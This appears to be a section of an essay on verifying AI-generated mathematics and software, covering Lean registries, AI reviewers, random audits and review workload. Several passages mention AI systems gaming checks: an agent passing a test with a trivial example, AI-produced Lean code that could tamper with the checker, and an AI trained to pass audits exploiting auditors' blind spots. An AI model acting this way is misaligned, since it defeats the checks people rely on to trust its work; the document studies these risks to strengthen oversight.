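One of these tests exposed a problem with a theorem in the established literature. The theorem concerns methods for estimating a solution from data with an error of at most δ. In a simple case, it assumes that a single method has an error of at most c√(δρ) for every positive ρ, where c is a fixed constant and ρ limits the size of the solutions under consideration. The solution 0 is within every size limit, so when the true solution is 0, this bound must hold however small ρ is. The method's error must therefore be zero, so it has to return 0 for all data within δ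 of zero.

Tikhonov regularisation, one of the standard methods, returns 0 only if the data are exactly zero, so it can satisfy the assumption only in a trivial problem where no other data are possible. The theorem is true, but Clason's own lecture notes had used it to prove that Tikhonov regularisation and other methods work. The methods do work, but the proofs in the notes fail.

An AI agent had at first passed the test by using the trivial problem as its example. The researchers discovered the difficulty only when they required non-trivial examples and one theorem still had none. They removed the theorem from the library, and no formal proof needed repair because the agents had never used it.

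The test would not have caught another mistake in AutoIP. A lemma says that if a space U has finite dimension and a space V has a larger one, then V contains a non-zero vector perpendicular to everything in U. The first Lean version measured dimension with a function that returns 0 for infinite-dimensional spaces, so it treated an infinite-dimensional V as no larger than U and the lemma did not cover that case. The assumptions still hold for many finite-dimensional spaces, so examples that satisfy them are easy to find. To notice the gap, a reviewer has to know what the function returns for infinite-dimensional spaces.

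### Checking the proof apart from its author

The website that catalogues Erdős's problems received AI-written solutions for months and published guidance on how to increase confidence in them. In February 2026, Tao recommended this guidance to people judging the First Proof entries, and singled out formalisation in Lean as a way to gain very high confidence. He warned that a Lean certificate can still be worthless if an AI system produced it without expert supervision, for example because the code uses Lean's programming features to tamper with Lean itself.

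Registries have turned such advice into routine checks. That same month, GasStationManager's *VibeRegistry / slopnet* (2026) described one such registry on a Lean forum. Software checks each proof, and human experts can sign off that the formal statements match those in the literature.

A larger registry, Palomar, opened in August. An author submits a short "challenge" file containing the formal statement, along with a proof of any length and a description in ordinary language (Tao, 2026, *Palomar*). A comparator confirms that the proof establishes exactly what the challenge file states. A language model then judges whether the description appears to match that statement. Palomar also runs the independent checker nanoda, according to Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*.

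Registration is therefore strong evidence that the statement in the challenge file is true, and weaker evidence that the description is accurate. Tao, who advises the registry, stresses that its checks fall well short of peer review. But readers who doubt a description can check it against the challenge file without reading the proof. Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics* also publishes the libraries that each statement uses, so readers can see which definitions they need to trust.

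### What AI reviewers add

Clason and colleagues asked two AI systems to review AutoIP for matters such as generality, naming and ease of reuse. GPT-5.6 Sol raised about 300 objections. Claude Opus 5, which had written the code, acted on slightly more than half of them and rejected the rest. In a separate session, Claude then reviewed the revised code against the same criteria and raised more than 450 new objections. Waiting until AI reviewers have no more objections may therefore take a long time.

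Reviews that checked whether statements matched their descriptions were steadier. Claude Opus 5 reported mismatches in 17 of 224 items. The researchers then put each item's formal statement in its own file, and three rounds of review by the newer Opus 5.5 found one mismatch in total. They think the reorganisation helped, though the newer model may have too. An AI reviewer had approved the awkward definition that later took hours to repair.

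Lean Pool is an archive of formal mathematics that AI agents maintain. Ilin reports that when AI reviewers examined a submission more than once, they reached the same verdict in 37 of 69 pairs of reviews (54%). Some of the disagreements may have been justified, because the code or the reviewing model could have changed between reviews. Nobody independently judged which verdicts were right. Ilin also says that AI wrote almost all of the paper except one page, so its interpretations call for more caution than its counts.

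The reviews can be cheap. The median cost of 285 early reviews was about 20 cents. Six later ones, which used a system that divides large submissions into parts, had a median equivalent price of $89. Even that is less than a specialist would charge for a day's reading, so it makes sense to run such a review before asking a person to look. On Proofs and Prompts, Gehrunger recommends that authors run one before posting a manuscript and also check their older papers with AI.

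An AI reviewer may share the generator's blind spots, and comparing two reviewers doesn't necessarily reveal this. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 real mistakes in a library, another finds 15, and ten of these are the same. The second found half of the first's 20. If the two reviewers miss mistakes independently, the second probably found about half of all the mistakes, so there are about 30. Together they found 25, which leaves about five. But two copies of one model might find exactly the same 20, and the same calculation would then suggest that none remain, however many both had missed.

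Planting mistakes would measure the false-accept rate of an AI reviewer or a referee more directly, but the measured rate will be too low if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than the real ones.

### What a random audit can show

People can estimate the error rate of a large collection by carefully checking a random sample. If 300 sampled results are all correct, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 1% would leave only a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of finding no errors. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires 3,000 results with no errors. At half an hour per result, checking the smaller sample takes 150 hours and checking the larger one takes 1,500.

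These numbers hardly depend on the collection's size once it is large. Three hundred audits give nearly the same bound for 10,000 theorems as for ten million. Random audits are therefore the only kind of human checking that need not take more work as AI systems produce more.

The calculation assumes that auditors notice every error in the items they read. If they miss half, 300 clean audits show only that the error rate is below about 2%. Even if they miss none, finding one error in 300 items raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

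Even a 0.1% error rate may be too high for someone who uses many results together. If a theorem depends on 1,000 lemmas, each independently 99.9% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. For a 99.9% chance that all 1,000 are right, each would need an error rate of about one in a million. Confirming a rate that low by sampling would take about three million audits with no errors found, so reading the 1,000 lemmas would be much quicker.

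A formal proof avoids most of this accumulation, because the kernel checks every lemma and every use of it. A misleadingly named lemma can't make the final theorem false. The calculation still applies to chains of results checked only by people reading them, and to large programs built from parts that nobody has proved correct.

Sampling also can't show whether one critical item is correct. A library of 50,000 theorems with an error rate below 1% could still contain hundreds of wrong ones. If a security system relies on a theorem that no auditor has read, the system's users know only that the theorem comes from a fairly reliable collection. It may also be harder than the average theorem and more likely to be wrong, so users should have someone check it directly.

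Audits are even weaker against errors that somebody has hidden. If one theorem in 50,000 is deliberately misleading, 300 random audits have a 0.6% chance of including it. If auditors always skip long files, they will miss any error in those files, however many short ones they read. An AI system trained to produce work that passes audits could learn to exploit such a habit without anyone intending it. Auditors can make errors harder to hide by drawing the sample from the whole collection after its authors can no longer change it, and by giving heavily used items a higher chance of selection.

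### Libraries, journals and labels

Mathlib has the strictest human review of the large Lean libraries. Its reviewers judge whether a contribution's statements are right and whether it is general, fits with the rest of the library and will be easy to maintain. Contributors may use AI if they disclose it and understand what they submit. This standard makes Mathlib's definitions valuable to everyone else, but it takes a lot of work. Buzzard's blog post *Accelerating mathematics* mentions more than 2,000 open proposals. At the library's average pace over its first nine years, its reviewers would need about 50 years to admit as much code as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains.

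AI agents review Tau Ceti, the AI-generated library that Axiom used, following plans and criteria written by people. The library had 1.46 million lines by September 2026. In AutoIP, people compare the statements but never read the proofs. Mathlib's method suits definitions that thousands of later theorems will use, and AutoIP's suits most theorems. Tau Ceti's is reasonable for material that nobody relies on yet, as long as readers can tell how it was reviewed.

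Some projects tell readers which contributions have been carefully reviewed. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) describes Physlib, a physics library with a carefully reviewed core and a separate section, PhyslibAlpha, for contributions with lighter review. Readers can use both but know to be more careful with PhyslibAlpha. OpenAI gave readers of its October release much less information. According to Leech and colleagues, only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

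A label is useful only if readers know what somebody checked and in which version. AutoIP records whether an author or an AI agent compared each statement with its description. It also stores a digital fingerprint of both texts and the definitions they rely on. If any of these changes, the record expires and somebody has to compare the statement and description again. A new proof of the same statement doesn't affect the record. *GenLimitLib* (2026) describes a similar system for a library about machine learning theory, where a change reopens only the audits it affects, so people can revise a large library without rereading all of it.

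ProofForum, which the mathematician Marco Trombetti started with friends and colleagues, is for proofs that may have no formal version. Trombetti proposes in *ProofForum* (2026) that people work in public to find gaps in AI-generated arguments, repair and simplify the arguments, and eventually certify them. They would all get visible credit for this work. The site would also show which problems AI systems had already attempted, so that people don't pay for the same search twice.

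Trombetti has posted AI-generated papers there without checking every detail, and says that this is partly the point of the experiment. DeMillo and Lipton would object that he is asking strangers to do his checking. A repository imposes less on people than a request to referee, because they choose what to read, but most of its papers may then go unread. Credit for checking could attract some readers, and labeling the remaining papers as unchecked would help.

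Computational Complexity notes that some authors now use a Lean proof as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing a readable account of it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. An early formal proof gives readers of an arXiv preprint evidence sooner, but the author may then put off the explanation until there is less reason to write it.

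Other rules deal with who does the reviewing. PREreview, a site where people publish reviews of preprints, noticed reviews that seemed to be undeclared AI work, and reviewers who declared using AI but posted several reviews very quickly. Sansing (2026) writes in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that the site expects every review to have a human author. This makes someone answerable for each review but doesn't ensure that they read the paper carefully. A journal could also ask reviewers to list the statements and steps they checked, which would give readers more information than a bare recommendation to publish.

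### Do libraries that nobody reads decay?

Updates to Lean and Mathlib can stop old proofs from compiling. Ilin counted how many of Lean Pool's projects broke at each upgrade.

| Upgrade to Lean version | Projects | Stopped compiling |
|---|---|---|
| 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 (75%) |
| 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 (64%) |
| 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 (70%) |
| 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 (13%) |
| 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 (2%) |
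| 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 (51%) |

AI agents repaired most of this damage. At the last upgrade, 95 of 97 repair jobs succeeded, and after further work on the remaining problems the whole archive compiled again. A few years ago people would have had to make these repairs, so there is now less reason to fear that unread proofs will stop working.

A different risk is that the repairs can change what a theorem says. During that upgrade, some supporting theorems acquired stronger assumptions, so they now apply to fewer cases. The archive compiles, which shows that the new versions are correct, but not that they say the same as the old ones. Someone who had read and approved an old statement could keep trusting it after its meaning had changed. AutoIP's expiring records would prompt them to review it again.

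Unread libraries may also be harder to build on. *Lean Census* (2026) finds that AI-generated libraries have longer proofs than human-written ones, state more intermediate facts, and devote more of their text to definitions and theorems used only once in the library. Their purpose may explain some of this, since one-off proofs by Mathlib community members have a similar structure. The study leaves open whether these measurements match what maintainers mean by quality. But a library whose parts nobody reuses loses one of the main benefits of formal mathematics, that people can read a definition once and rely on it many times.

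### The same division for programs

Programmers agree less on what to check, because most programs have no complete specification. Open pull requests for Apache DataFusion, an open-source system for querying data, rose from about 300 in summer 2026 to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 of them in under three hours. Lamb (2026) says in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that he still sees a lot of AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or a problem nobody has.

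Lamb used to think that anyone who made the effort to write a change deserved a review. Since the autumn he and his colleagues have tried to match their effort to the author's. The project limits how many pull requests one person can have open. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), he says he will concentrate on reviewing pull requests from people who use the software. Users are more likely to know what it should do, which an AI reviewer can't discover from the code.

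Maintainers of the programming language Rust had similar reasons for adopting a policy on AI contributions in 2026. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, writes that polished work no longer shows effort or understanding, and that making code easier to write adds to an existing shortage of reviewers. The 239 practitioners surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* were willing to review AI-written changes rather than reject them outright, provided that a change was limited in scope, had a clear reason and evidence beyond the automatic tests, and came from someone who would answer questions and maintain it later. Under these conditions, the contributor has to do some of the checking, as in DeMillo and Lipton's meeting test.

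Limits on submissions protect reviewers' time but don't show that the accepted code is correct. To check correctness, a team can divide a program much as mathematicians divide a formal proof. People review the specification and the interfaces, where one part of the program exchanges data with another or with the outside world. AI systems prove that the critical parts meet their specifications, and tests cover the rest.

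In a payment service, for example, people might agree that a transfer must never change the total amount of money and that no request may be paid twice. An AI system could write the code that moves the money and prove both properties. Reviewers would read the properties and the connection to the bank, because the proof relies on assumptions about how the bank's messages behave. Most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems were at such connections. Tests would be enough for the receipt's layout.

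The audit arithmetic shows why the team shouldn't rely on tests alone for the payments. If 3,000 randomly chosen payments go through correctly, the failure rate in similar use is probably below 0.1%. A service that handles a million payments a day could still get up to 1,000 of them wrong. A random sample is also weak evidence of how the program would stand up to an attacker.

### If statements become the next bottleneck

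Clason and colleagues have already run into the next shortage, which is human review. AI agents had compared all of AutoIP's roughly 200 statements with their descriptions, but the researchers had read only 47 of the 88 definitions and theorems that were new to the library, and possibly some smaller results, though they don't say how many. They prioritized the 22 definitions that construct new objects and read all of them. They doubt that this work will take less effort as models improve, because somebody has to decide what a statement's author meant.

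Suppose 40 specialists each spend an hour a week for 50 weeks reviewing AI-generated results in their field, a total of 2,000 hours. If AI systems produce 1,000 results that year, refereeing them all at nine hours each would take 9,000 hours. The specialists could divide their time differently if every result came with a formal proof that had passed two independent checkers.

| Task | Amount | Hours |
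|---|---|---|
| Compare each formal statement with its description | 1,000 at half an hour | 500 |
| Have a second person repeat a random sample | 300 at half an hour | 150 |
| Read the arguments that matter most to the field | 50 at 20 hours | 1,000 |
| Recheck changed statements and settle disagreements | As needed | 350 |

If AI systems produced 10,000 results, comparing the statements would take 5,000 hours, and this plan would fail too. The specialists could still audit a random sample in 150 hours and read the statements that people wanted to use. The rest would stay labeled as compared only by AI systems. Anyone who later needed one of those theorems could spend half an hour checking its statement before building on it.

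The half-hour figure depends on reviewers already knowing most of the definitions, which will be true more often if people review shared definitions first. Reading a definition helps people trust every theorem that uses it, while reading a proof helps with only one. For example, experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis when Alpöge's proof arrived.
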